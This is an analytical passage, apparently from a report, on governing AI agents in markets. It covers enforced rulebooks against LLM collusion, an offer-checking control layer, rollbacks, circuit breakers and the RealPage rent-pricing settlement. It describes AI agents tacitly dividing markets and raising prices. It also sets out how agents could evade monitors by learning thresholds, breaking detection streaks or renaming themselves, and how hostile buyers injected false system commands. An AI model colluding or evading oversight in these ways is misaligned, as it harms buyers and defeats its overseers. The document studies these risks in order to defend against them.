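Suppose Firm 2 stops making product A, and Firm 1 stops making B. Firm 2's case could go through these stages:

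1. **Detection.** The detector, which uses no language model, checks the public record of quantities for four signs. These are simultaneous changes in the same direction, outputs that stay unusually close together, one firm's dominance of a product, and a firm's concentration on one product. Firm 2's exit from A triggers the last of these, and Firm 1's resulting dominance of A triggers the third. The detector opens a case.
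2. **Warning.** The enforcement program checks that the rulebook allows a warning, issues it and logs it. Firm 2 pays nothing, but both firms' prompts now show that it is under review. In one actual run, a firm under review in round 5 faced a review period lasting until round 11.
3. **Fine.** If Firm 2 still makes only B, it loses 35% of its profit for the round. Repeated violations raise the rate to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum fine of 200. On a profit of 1,800, the fines would be 630, 1,350 and 1,800.
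4. **Suspension.** As a last resort, the software sets Firm 2's production to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
5. **Restoration.** If Firm 2 starts making A again before it reaches that point, two clean rounds earn it a credit, which lowers its fine by one level. The software withholds relief while the HHI is above 0.65. Firm 2 then has a short "rehabilitated" status before it returns to normal, and a relapse puts it back under review.

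Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect the penalties to deter collusion if

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δπ is 356 per round. If each round of division carries a separate risk of a fine, a fine of 630 is enough when the chance of paying it is at least 56%, and a fine of 1,800 is enough at 20%.

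### Lower scores with the rulebook

The researchers rated each run on a collusion scale from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The rating combined how much one firm dominated each product and how unevenly a firm divided its output between products, both compared with the competitive outcome.

| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
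| Runs rated strong or severe | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs rated severe | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Average rise in HHI over the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Both firms' profit over a run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The rulebook lowered the mean tier for all six pairs. A test that treated each pair as one observation gave p = 0.03, the lowest value possible with six pairs. Because the same three models made up all six pairs, this is somewhat weaker evidence than six independent results would be. The ban lowered the mean from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast firms but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms.

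The two conditions also differed in what agents were told, as well as in the penalties. Under the rulebook, agents received a new notice every round with their status, their rival's status and advice to diversify across products. Agents with the written ban received the same text each time. No condition in the main experiment included the notices without the fines, so the notices may account for part of the improvement.

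### Penalties and scores based on the same signals

Two of the detector's four signs, dominance of a product and concentration on one product, also make up the collusion tier. The researchers chose the size of the fines and credits partly by how well they reduced severe ratings. They then fixed these settings and collected new runs. This guards against a lucky choice of settings, but the results still depend on how well the ratings measure harm.

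Two further outcomes in the same market show how much this matters. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The first row assumes both firms do this, each favouring its cheaper product. In the second, they share both products equally but restrict output.

| Units of cheaper / other product, per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' total gain | Collusion tier |
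|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 3,613 | 4 (severe) |
| 30 / 30 | 70 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 0 (no evidence) |

The first pair gets the worst rating although buyers pay less than under competition, while the second gets the best rating although buyers pay as much as under full market division. The detector might flag the second pair because their outputs stay so close together, but the tier would still be 0. Firms that followed the advice to diversify and also cut production could therefore improve their score without helping buyers.

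*Institutional AI* does not report prices or buyers' gains, although Lin and colleagues had measured buyers' gains. Profits fell by 16% under the rulebook, but this drop includes the fines, which lower a firm's profit without lowering its price.

The profit figures don't show whether the ungoverned firms earned more than competing firms would have. The researchers compare the profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from a single round, which is 2,889 for both firms together. At that rate, competing firms would match the ungoverned firms' 79,829 in about 28 rounds. The paper doesn't give the length of its runs, but one of its sample notices comes from round 25. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, the ungoverned firms earned a little over half of the competitive profit.

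The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the rulebook made production less lopsided. It is still unclear whether the rulebook saved buyers money, but the prices from the existing runs could probably show this.

### How often the software punished ordinary competition

The software warned, fined or suspended at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The researchers say they set the thresholds to keep false alarms low, but they don't report a false-alarm rate.

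As a rough check, about 29% of the ungoverned runs got only a mild or moderate rating, which would be 26 runs out of 90. If the governed firms would have behaved similarly without the rulebook, at least 17 of the runs with a penalty would have ended with one of these lower ratings anyway. Some of those firms may still have colluded for a few rounds, so the penalties in those 17 runs may not all have been mistakes.

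Early experimentation is one likely cause of false alarms. The first penalty took effect around round 5 on average, when agents had little market history and had been told to try many allocations. Two firms that both raise output after seeing a high price could also trigger the check for simultaneous changes.

No run under any regime received a rating of 0, because even a slight excess over the competitive benchmark counts as mild collusion. A better test would run simple programs that choose competitive quantities, with some random variation, under the same rulebook and count how often they incurred penalties.

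### More firms, and firms that learn the thresholds

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave markets with three or more firms to future work. Their thresholds would need to change for such markets. If two of four firms made only A and the other two made only B, each product could have an HHI of 0.5, below the 0.65 that blocks relief. The check on dominance would then miss the division, although the check on each firm's concentration would still detect it.

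The researchers also leave deliberate evasion to future work, although a firm can learn much about what to avoid from the public rulebook and the notices. The average HHI under the rulebook was about 0.63, just below the 0.65 limit. This could be a coincidence, since results varied widely between runs, but we would also expect it if agents changed their output only as much as they had to. The software refused 244 requests to suspend a firm because the firm had not shown signs of coordination for enough rounds in a row. An agent that worked out this rule could divide the market in most rounds and compete occasionally to break the streak.

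### When bans work, and what fines should depend on

Written bans have had very different effects in other studies. The instruction that Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini brought its prices almost down to cost. But the DeepSeek-R1 agents in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) kept colluding despite such an instruction, and the threat of oversight in the double auction failed once management demanded high margins. A ban is easy to add, but a firm would have to test it with its own model and prompt before relying on it.

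*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested a ban and a financial penalty in the same two-seller pricing game, using DeepSeek-V3.1. The ban, a warning in the prompt, lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. The penalty, which subtracted expected damages from the sellers' profits, brought prices close to that level and removed the significant difference between the two prompts taken from Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's experiment.

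That penalty's design follows work by the economist Joseph Harrington, who distinguishes fixed fines from damages that grow with the overcharge. In his model, a fixed fine alone doesn't change the price an established cartel eventually charges. Since the fine is the same at every price, the cartel may as well charge the most profitable one.

A fine set as a share of profit has a similar weakness. Two firms that divide the market and keep 65% of their profit still do best at a price of 70, unless a lower price makes detection less likely. Damages based on the overcharge would give them a reason to lower the price, because a smaller overcharge would mean smaller damages. At 70, each firm overcharges its buyers by 6.7 on each of 60 units, or about 400 in total. If it had to repay three times that amount, a 30% chance of detection would mean expected damages of about 360, more than the 356 it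 gains. However, calculating the overcharge requires knowing the competitive price, which is hard to establish outside a simulation.

### Adapting the tools used against human cartels

Competition authorities have other tools besides bans and fines. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) considers how these might work for agents, but tests none of its proposals. The table lists four of the tools and, for each, a problem that arises when someone can copy or rename an agent.

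| Tool | Use against human cartels | Possible version for agents | Problem with copies and new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, exclusion from contracts, prison | Fines, loss of communication channels, suspension | A renamed agent starts with a clean record |
| Leniency | The first member to confess avoids punishment | The first agent to report and hand over its logs avoids the penalty | A reset agent has little to fear from later penalties, so it has less reason to confess |
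| Monitoring | Statistical checks of prices and bids, audits | Logs of messages, prices and memory; programs that search them | Copies of one model may act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Sealed bids, limits on price signals, easier entry for new firms | The same, plus changing partners and a mixture of models | Supposedly new competitors may be copies of existing ones |

#### Sanctions

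In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel. A manufacturer can't escape such a fine by changing a few parts of its trucks, but Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could make a 1% change to a penalised model and present it as a new one. They also note that it is difficult to trace a collusive outcome to a particular agent or part of its training.

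Renaming would work especially well against the rulebook in *Institutional AI*, because a first violation brings only a warning. A firm that opened a new account after every warning would never pay a fine. Firms in the experiment couldn't do this because each had one fixed identity and no way to leave. As with rate limits, an open market would have to tie the record and the fine to a verified firm or a deposit. The operator could then fine the firm without identifying which version of its agent had colluded.

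#### Leniency

One of the truck manufacturers, MAN, revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. The prospect of immunity gives each member a reason to confess before another does.

Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's version for pricing software. The first seller to cut its price receives a revenue guarantee, which pays out only if the others cut their prices in response. In the Cournot example, a firm stays out of its rival's product for fear of losing 356 a round, and a guarantee that covered this loss would remove the fear. In Banerjee's theory, all the sellers then return to competitive prices at once, so the guarantee never pays out.

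Agents might exploit such a scheme by taking turns to collude and report each other. They could also make false accusations against rivals, and checking these might cost more than the scheme saves. In the vending simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol came close to making a false accusation when it complained about a rival that had only matched its price cut.

Leniency also depends on cartel members knowing that they are in a cartel. Lin and colleagues' agents divided the market without exchanging messages, so an agent in their position might have no agreement to report. Leniency is better suited to cases like Jules and Omar's plan in the vehicle market, where the messages were evidence.

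#### Monitoring

Software can record far more about agents than an authority usually learns about executives, including what the agents remembered and which tools they used. But it is hard to tell coordination from similar behaviour with a common cause, and reading the agents' reasoning may not be enough. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, researchers steered agents' reasoning towards collusion or competition, and another language model that read the reasoning couldn't tell the difference.

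Investigators can copy AI agents and rerun them, which they can't do with the managers of a truck company. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying an episode with the communication reduced or removed to see whether the coordination continues. Cahyono did something similar with saved pairs of colluding agents. Such tests require access to the agents and their memories, which competing firms may be unwilling to give.

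#### Market design

Changing a market's rules can make collusion harder before it starts. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price without the others seeing it in time to respond. The European Commission persuaded container shipping companies to stop announcing price increases they weren't committed to, because rivals could use the announcements to coordinate.

New competitors can break up an existing arrangement. When Free Mobile entered the French market in 2012, the three established operators introduced the low-cost brands they had held back. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested three remedies in simulation. Adding an extra seller, a "random entrant", had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for the larger market.

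Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing models from different developers, though results from Lee's pricing markets suggest that this is not reliable on its own. They also propose giving agents changing pseudonyms so that the agents can't form stable partnerships. On its own, this would conflict with sanctions, which depend on a lasting identity. A market could do both if the operator kept a list of firms' real names and hid them from other firms, but the operator would then have to protect a list that any cartel would find useful.

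## Checks before a deal and ways to undo it

In *Institutional AI*, a firm paid a fine only after it had divided the market, and by then any harm to its buyers was done. Software can also check an offer before the other side sees it. If a bad deal still gets through, the parties may be able to cancel it, reverse the payment or claim compensation.

### A check on every offer

*Organizational Control Layer* (2026) separates what a seller's agent proposes from what the marketplace carries out. The language model writes its next move, such as a price of $85, in a fixed format. Before the move reaches the buyer, ordinary software checks it against limits the model can't change, including the seller's lowest acceptable price, the actions the agent may take and the information it must keep private. The software can approve the move, revise it, block it or escalate it to a person or a more trusted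 program, and it logs what it did and why.

In the version the researchers tested, escalation meant that the software replaced a forbidden price with the nearest permitted one, without involving a person. If the seller's floor was $90, an offer of $85 became $90. The limits sit outside the model, so a firm can keep them when it changes models.

The researchers tested the layer in AgenticPay, a simulated market in which buyers' and sellers' agents haggle with private price limits. They had a language model write instructions for 50 hostile buyers. Some demanded absurdly low prices and threatened to shame the seller in public, some tried to move the payment off the platform, and some typed false system commands to get a refund. Others refused to say what they wanted or wasted the seller's time.

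The layer intercepted a forbidden move in 94% of conversations when the seller ran on GPT-5.4, 82% with Gemini 3.1 and 60% with Qwen 3.5. These percentages count the conversations in which the layer stopped something, so they are not detection rates. The 60% may mean that the Qwen seller proposed fewer forbidden moves, not that the layer missed more of them. For GPT-5.4 only, the paper also gives the share of conversations in which a violation got through.

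| GPT-5.4 seller, 50 hostile buyers | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that ended in a deal | 94% | 96% |
| Conversations that ended in a deal with no violation | 12% | 96% |
| Conversations with at least one violation carried out | 88% | 0% |
| Average number of rounds | 5.36 | 2.58 |
| Seller's average reward | 26.95 | 18.39 |

The 0% violation rate is partly built into the test, because the layer blocks whatever breaks its rules and the researchers appear to count violations by the same rules. If the privacy filter missed a request for bank details, the count would probably miss it too. People who read a sample of the conversations might find such cases. Every buyer in the test was hostile, so the test also can't show how often the layer would obstruct an honest one.

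The seller's reward, which is its margin above the floor minus a small penalty for each round, fell by about a third. The researchers attribute this to the loss of inflated rewards from deals that broke the rules. Another possible cause is how the layer revises prices. Raising an offer from $85 to the $90 floor prevents a loss, but it also gives the buyer the lowest price the seller would accept. A buyer who keeps pushing and keeps getting $90 will soon guess that it is the floor. *Organizational Control Layer* leaves attackers who exploit this rule to future work. A firm could make the floor harder to guess by having the software repeat its previous offer instead of offering the floor price.

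### The cost when there is little room to bargain

The researchers also ran 50 negotiations in each of five more ordinary markets. The seller opened at $260 in the market with a high opening price and at $180 in the other four.

| Market | Seller's floor | Buyer's cap | Deals within both limits, without the layer | Deals within both limits, with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | $80 | $140 | 14 | 16 |
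| Default | $90 | $120 | 28 | 37 |
| Narrow gap | $115 | $120 | 46 | 44 |
| High opening price | $90 | $120 | 40 | 34 |
| Four rounds at most | $90 | $120 | 22 | 27 |

The layer helped in three markets and hurt in two. Two fewer deals respected both sides' limits when the gap between floor and cap was only $5, and six fewer did when the opening price was high. The researchers attribute this to the layer restricting large price jumps, which an unchecked seller can keep making until it lands in the narrow overlap. A drop of two deals in 50 could easily be chance, and a drop of six could be too. The gain of nine in the default market is only slightly stronger evidence of a real effect.

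In the two markets where the layer did worse, all 50 negotiations still ended in a deal, but buyers seem to have been worse off. In the narrow market, the reward formula implies an average price of about $120.00 without the layer and $120.30 with it, against a buyer's cap of $120. In the wide market, it implies an average of about $140.60 without the layer. That is just above the buyer's cap of $140, so most of the deals that broke a limit there must have been too expensive for the buyer rather than too cheap for the seller. The layer checked only the seller's moves and apparently had no access to the buyer's cap.

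A narrow gap also leaves little room for error in the limits. Suppose a firm's costs have fallen but nobody has updated the software, so its floor is $6 too high. In the wide market, the floor becomes $86 and the two sides still have $54 to bargain over. In the narrow market, the floor becomes $121, which is more than the buyer will pay, so the two sides miss a sale that would have made them $5 better off in total.

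A check of this kind protects only the firm that runs it. In the earlier example of two sellers with a cost of 60, a collusive price of 100 is above the sellers' floor and within the buyer's limit, so checks on both sides would approve it. The layer could also strengthen a cartel. If both sellers set their floor at 100, the software would raise any lower offer to 100, so neither seller's agent could undercut the other.

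### Cancelling, reversing and compensating

Limits like these can't anticipate every mistake, so a market also needs ways to undo deals. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes this among the systems that society should build around agents, just as roads need traffic lights as well as trained drivers. The paper calls a tool that voids or undoes an agent's action a rollback, and treats the conditions for using it as a separate question.

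Chan and colleagues argue that rollbacks are useful even if few organisations adopt them, whereas a communication protocol is useless until others adopt it. Their example is a company run by agents, which can easily undo a mistaken change to pay or to its internal data. That works because the company controls everything the change affected. A deal also changes the other side's position, so one party's rollback tool can correct its own records but can't recover its money.

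An action is easy to reverse if someone has kept a copy of the earlier state, one party controls everything that changed, and nobody has yet relied on the result. A new price in a seller's own catalogue meets all three conditions until a buyer accepts it. An accepted offer stops meeting them once the seller turns other buyers away. Revealing information can't be reversed. After Rowan's agent mentioned a budget of up to $100, cancelling could not have made the other agents' principals forget it.

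Suppose a buyer's agent misreads its instructions and agrees to pay 65 for a bicycle that its principal values at only 40. The seller turns away a customer who had offered 60. The remedies still available depend on when the principal notices the mistake.

| Remedy | What happens | What it costs in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel before settlement | Nobody has paid or delivered, so both sides are simply released | The seller's next-best offer is now 50, which is 15 less than the agreed price |
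| Reverse the payment after delivery | The seller refunds 65 and the buyer returns the bicycle | Return delivery costs 10 and the used bicycle sells for 45, a loss of 30 |
| Compensate afterwards | The buyer keeps the bicycle and receives money for the mistake | The principal has paid 25 more than the bicycle is worth to him |

Before settlement, cancelling is worthwhile because the principal can pay the seller 15 for the lost sale and still be 10 better off than if he kept the bicycle. After delivery, reversing the deal costs 30 and avoids a loss of only 25, so it's cheaper to leave the bicycle where it is and settle the matter with money. The sooner a principal learns of a deal, the more likely it is that undoing it makes sense.

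All three remedies leave someone with a loss. If the buyer may cancel for free, the seller bears it despite having done nothing wrong. If the buyer has to compensate the seller, the buyer bears it and may in turn claim it from the company that supplied the agent. It seems best to put the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented the mistake. Here that is the buyer's side, because a seller can't know that an agent has misread private instructions.

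Reversing only the payment would encourage fraud, because the buyer would have both the money and the goods. The refund should therefore depend on the return of the goods. An escrow account makes refunds simpler, because it holds the money while the buyer checks the goods. Once it releases the payment, the market has to recover the money from the seller, who may already have spent it.

Rollbacks are also much better suited to mistakes than to collusion. Chan and colleagues consider them most useful against misuse and malfunctioning agents, and recommend other tools for problems of cooperation between agents. Cartel members have no reason to ask for a reversal, and buyers who don't know about the cartel won't know to ask for one. By the time someone discovers the cartel, the buyers will usually have used what they bought, so they can only be compensated.

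### How a right to cancel can be abused

A right to cancel lets one side back out while the other side is bound. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 80 and may cancel free of charge until tomorrow, when the market price will be either 70 or 90 with equal probability. The buyer will keep the deal if the price rises to 90, but cancel and buy elsewhere if it falls to 70.

| Tomorrow's price | Seller receives if the deal is binding | Seller receives if the buyer can cancel free |
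|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | 80 |
| 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Average | 80 | 75 |

The right to cancel is worth 5 to the buyer and costs the seller 5. A person might forget to check the price again, but an agent can check it for every purchase its principal makes. Sellers who expect this will charge more to cover their losses, so customers who never cancel will also pay more.

Free cancellation also makes it cheaper to negotiate with many sellers at once, because it removes the charge for surplus acceptances in Xu and Zhu's model. Even more sellers may then hold stock for a customer who won't buy it. A competitor could tie up a seller's stock on purpose by agreeing to buy all of it and cancelling just before the deadline.

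A right to cancel can also make the deal record easier to falsify. In the example of sham trades, a seller had to sell a unit to its own second account and buy it back. If the market records deals as soon as agents accept them, the second account can instead agree to pay 95, let other buyers see the price and then cancel without paying anything. A market can prevent this by leaving deals out of its price history until the right to cancel has expired.

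A cancellation fee paid to the seller deals with most of these problems. With a fee of 10, the buyer in the table gains nothing by cancelling when the price falls to 70, because it would pay 80 in total either way. A principal whose agent has overspent by thousands would still pay 10 to cancel. The fee therefore discourages speculation much more than the correction of serious mistakes. But a fixed fee that is reasonable for a server is far too high for a cup of coffee, so the fee probably has to depend on the price or on how long the seller held the goods.

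Some cancellations that annoy sellers are good for the market. If one member of a cartel cuts its price, buyers who have just agreed to the collusive price can switch to that member while their right to cancel lasts. This increases the member's gain from undercutting, which makes the cartel harder to hold together.

### Who has the power to reverse a deal

Who can undo a deal depends on how much governance the two agents share. Reid and colleagues use the same factor to distinguish their three settings.

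| Setting | Basis for trust | Who can undo a deal |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent, as in Project Deal | The organisation knows every agent | That organisation, on its own |
| Several organisations accept common rules, as in a marketplace for firms' agents | The shared rules and whoever runs them | Both parties together, or the marketplace if the rules allow it |
| Nobody governs the whole, as on the open internet | Whatever an agent can verify, which may be nothing | Both parties together, or possibly a court |

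In the first setting, an organisation can save checkpoints during a long task and return all its agents to the last sound one. In a deal between organisations, the other side starts to act on the deal by shipping goods, setting stock aside or hiring subcontractors, and the first organisation cannot control these steps. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. Getting out of the deal then depends on the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure or the law, all of which work at human speed.

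They also warn that a firm can misjudge which setting it is in. A company that builds a sales agent for human customers may think it governs the only agent involved, but that stops being true once a customer sends their own agent. Some firms already use agents on one side of a negotiation. Agents from the software company Pactum, for example, negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but people still answer for the suppliers. Those people slow the process down and may query an odd order. When both sides use agents, a firm has far less time to notice a mistake before the other side acts on it.

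### A spending limit that changed too late

Reid and colleagues give an example of how such a mistake could happen. A company sends an agent to a marketplace to buy server hardware from other firms' sales agents, and authorises it to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permissions system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's only practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

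The example gives no final price, so suppose it was $15,000. An external check like the one in *Organizational Control Layer* would have stopped the purchase only if it had looked up the current limit. If it had used a copy of the limit saved on the first day, it would have compared $15,000 with $20,000 and approved the deal.

Reid and colleagues suggest two remedies. The agent could ask for confirmation before it commits, and the marketplace could add a clearance period during which either principal can still stop the transaction. Which remedy helps depends on when the manager notices the error.

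| When the manager corrects the limit | What can stop the purchase | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent commits | A fresh look at the limit, which shows that $15,000 is too much | Some wasted negotiation |
| After the agent commits but during the clearance period | Cancellation, before any money or hardware moves | The seller's lost time and perhaps another customer |
| After the clearance period | Nothing automatic, so the company has to start a dispute | Up to $15,000, less whatever the hardware is worth to the company |

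If the agent had asked the manager to confirm the $15,000, the manager might have noticed that the limit was wrong. A purely automatic check can't catch that mistake because it compares the price with whatever limit the manager last entered.

In a dispute, the seller would have a good case because the manager entered the wrong number, the buyer's own software failed to pass on the correction, and the seller could see neither mistake. The seller's case would be weaker if the marketplace let it look up the buyer's agent's current limit before accepting, but that would also reveal how much the buyer could pay. A better design would have the marketplace confirm only whether the buyer's agent may agree to a particular price, and only after both agents have settled on it.

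A clearance period delays every deal, even when nobody makes a mistake. If it lasts 24 hours, every seller waits an extra day before it can safely ship, and every buyer gets its purchase a day later. That hardly matters for a server that took days to negotiate, but it would rule out buying a few seconds of computing time. A market could require the period only for deals above a certain value, but it would then have to count related purchases together, since an agent could otherwise split one order of $15,000 into fifteen of $1,000.

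### Which controls belong to whom

Reid and colleagues assign each control to the part of the system that can implement it. In systems with shared rules, those parts are the firm that deploys the agent, the agreement all the firms sign, and the platform's infrastructure.

| Who acts | Before a deal | After a deal, or when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying firm | Checks the agent's authority at each important step; has a person approve large or irreversible purchases | Reviews its own agents' messages and reasoning |
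| Shared agreement | Sets standards of conduct; requires joint tests | Names arbitrators, the evidence they accept and the periods for cancelling; requires firms to share monitoring data and report incidents |
| Platform | Has both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format; delays transactions | Holds deals for a clearance period; monitors all agents together; triggers circuit breakers |

The right to cancel depends on both the agreement and the platform. If the agreement gives a buyer 24 hours to withdraw but the platform releases the payment sooner, the buyer may have to recover money that has already been paid out. If the platform holds the payment but the agreement has no cancellation rules, the hold only delays a dispute over who may withdraw.

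Confirming the terms in a fixed format can catch misunderstandings about what they mean. For example, two agents may agree to a "deadline" of Friday when one means the day the goods leave the warehouse and the other means the day they arrive. If each agent must fill in separate fields for dispatch and delivery, the software can detect the difference before the deal becomes binding. Signed logs can later prove which terms each agent accepted, but not how its principal understood them.

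Human approval is the most familiar of these controls and one of the easiest to overload. Reid and colleagues propose capping the number of reviews per person and pausing less important agents when the queue exceeds the cap. They also suggest adding known bad cases to the queue. If a firm plants 20 purchases that break its rules and its reviewers approve 12, the firm knows that approval offers little protection at that workload.

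The evidence for the list as a whole is thin. Reid and colleagues draw on published research and conversations with industry, but they don't test the controls. They present the controls as options for firms to weigh against cost and risk, and don't recommend a particular set. Researchers could fill part of the gap fairly simply by running a simulated market with clearance periods of different lengths, giving some agents the wrong spending limits, and comparing the losses avoided with the sales lost to abusive cancellations.

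### Watching and pausing a whole market

Firms can't be relied on to police collusion alone, because a firm whose agent colludes makes more money and has little reason to look for the cause. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared agreement to require firms to monitor their agents, and the platform to look for suspicious patterns across all agents. These include prices that move together, bids that reinforce each other, and supposedly independent sellers that react in the same way.

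In their example, several sellers' agents raise prices step by step because each sees the others follow. If the firms' own monitoring misses this, the platform notices the matching increases and automatically suspends the agents. The pricing experiments suggest automatic suspension would often go wrong. In Lee's markets, high prices were mostly left over from even higher opening prices, so a monitor that looked for joint increases could have missed them. The monitor might also suspend every competing seller after a supplier raises its wholesale price, because they would all charge more at about the same time. Suspicious price movements are a good reason to check the sellers' costs, but not to penalize the sellers automatically.

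Circuit breakers are better suited to sudden instability. Reid and colleagues imagine a market with a few energy or insurance companies and many customers whose agents all look for the lowest price. One company lowers its price slightly, and a large share of the customers switch to it at once. It can't cope with the demand and raises its price, so they all leave for the next-cheapest company, where the same thing happens. A circuit breaker would slow or pause switching when too many customers move within a short time. Stock exchanges use similar pauses. Automated trading contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which American shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value.

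The same pause could protect a cartel, however, because a seller that undercuts a cartel also attracts a rush of customers. In the earlier model, two colluding sellers earn 20 each per round, and one that undercuts the other takes the whole 40 once. Suppose a circuit breaker stops all switching for the rest of the round as soon as 10% of the market's customers have moved. The undercutting seller then serves 60% of the market and earns only 24. Keeping to the high price is worth 20/(1 − δ), so undercutting doesn't pay if

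20/(1 − δ) ≥ 24, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/6.

Without the circuit breaker, the sellers needed a δ of at least 1/2. A pause that calms the market therefore lets much less patient sellers sustain a high price. A platform could reduce this effect by keeping pauses short and letting customers who had already asked to switch do so afterwards at the lower price.

Reid and colleagues recommend secret triggers for circuit breakers that protect a shared resource, so that agents can't stay just below the threshold. *Institutional AI* instead uses a public rulebook. When triggers are secret, honest traders can't tell what to avoid or whether a pause was justified, and an attacker can still find the threshold by increasing its activity until the market stops. One compromise would be to publish the kinds of behaviour that can trigger a pause but give the exact numbers only to an auditor.

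### When a failure spreads beyond one platform

A marketplace can pause trading and hold payments only on its own platform. Suppose a seller's agent, misled by a forged price record, sells ten servers far too cheaply on one platform. The buyer's agent resells them on a second platform within minutes, and the new owners offer them as security for loans on a third. The first platform can cancel its sale, but that doesn't return the servers. To restore the original position, all three platforms would have to reverse their transactions in the right order, and the later buyers, who did nothing wrong, would lose their purchases.

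Reid and colleagues count this among the unsolved problems of open environments. The necessary parts exist separately: stock exchanges have circuit breakers, software registries can withdraw a bad release, and computer security teams have procedures for responding to an incident together. But no standards body has brought the operators of agent platforms together to combine them. It's also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted trade across several platforms in response to a false alarm.

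Until such arrangements exist, a firm can mainly limit its own exposure. Reid and colleagues suggest that it treat unknown agents as untrustworthy, decide in advance how much to risk with them, and set hard limits on what its own agents can spend and how fast they can act. A limit of $1,000 a day keeps the first day's loss on a bad purchase from a stranger to $1,000, though it won't recover the money.

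## Competition law when software does the coordinating

A marketplace's rules bind only the firms that accept them, but competition law covers any firm that trades in a country. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust authorities rethink coordination for the digital age*, no case has yet tested that law on AI agents that make business decisions. The closest large case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The software doesn't bargain with tenants, and landlords can reject its advice. But the case raises the question of whether competitors can have agreed on prices if a program did the coordinating, and that question also applies to negotiating agents.

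### Rents based on rivals' private data

The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the federal allegations.

Landlords gave RealPage private details of rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and its software used them to recommend rents to competing landlords. A landlord with an empty flat normally has to guess how badly the building next door needs tenants. If software that uses that building's figures recommends waiting for a tenant who will pay $2,000, the landlord has less reason to offer the flat at $1,900.

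The Department also alleged that landlords had agreed with RealPage to use software that aligned their prices. This claim doesn't require the landlords to have agreed on a particular rent. Each signed its own licence, and the Department argued that they all knew what the software was designed to do. Some of the software's features allegedly overrode the normal calculation in ways that tended to push rents up. The Department further claimed that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software, because rivals couldn't compete without a similar pool of private data.

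RealPage says that its use of pooled data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. The federal case against the company ended without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, so no court decided who was right.

### What RealPage agreed to change

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed with RealPage's consent on 24 November 2025, sets separate rules for recommending rents and for training the models that generate the recommendations.

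| Practice | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | The software may use the landlord's own private data and public data, but not other landlords' private data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Other landlords' private data must be at least 12 months old and not come from a lease still in force |
| Learning local patterns | Three existing models may learn differences between states but nothing finer; other models trained on such data may learn only nationwide patterns |
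| Accepting rents automatically | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| Capping daily changes | The cap must be the same for increases and decreases, and the landlord chooses it |
| Overriding a recommendation | RealPage may not obstruct this or reward landlords for accepting |
| Meetings of competing landlords | RealPage may not host discussions of pricing strategies or of trends based on private data |

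The rule on caps matters because rents stay high for longer when software can raise them faster than it can lower them. Suppose the software can raise a $2,000 rent by 5% a day but lower it by only 1%. After one increase to $2,100, returning to $2,000 takes five days. With a 5% cap in both directions, it takes one day.

A court-appointed monitor checks compliance for three years, which the Department can extend by up to 18 months.

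These terms restrict the use of private data much more than they restrict coordination. RealPage may still use asking rents posted publicly online, and the agents in Anthropic's pricing game needed only a public listings board to match one another's prices. Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* quotes a critic who called the settlement a "green light" for algorithmic price-fixing across the economy. That seems too strong, since the settlement does restrict software that pools competitors' private data, but it does little about software that reads their public prices.

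### Where the case stands

The government told the court that the RealPage settlement fully resolved its concerns, despite criticism from a group that wants tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

The approval did not end the states' claims. North Carolina confirmed that its case was continuing, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. RealPage has argued that the federal settlement leaves the states nothing to sue over, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states asked the court to reject that argument.

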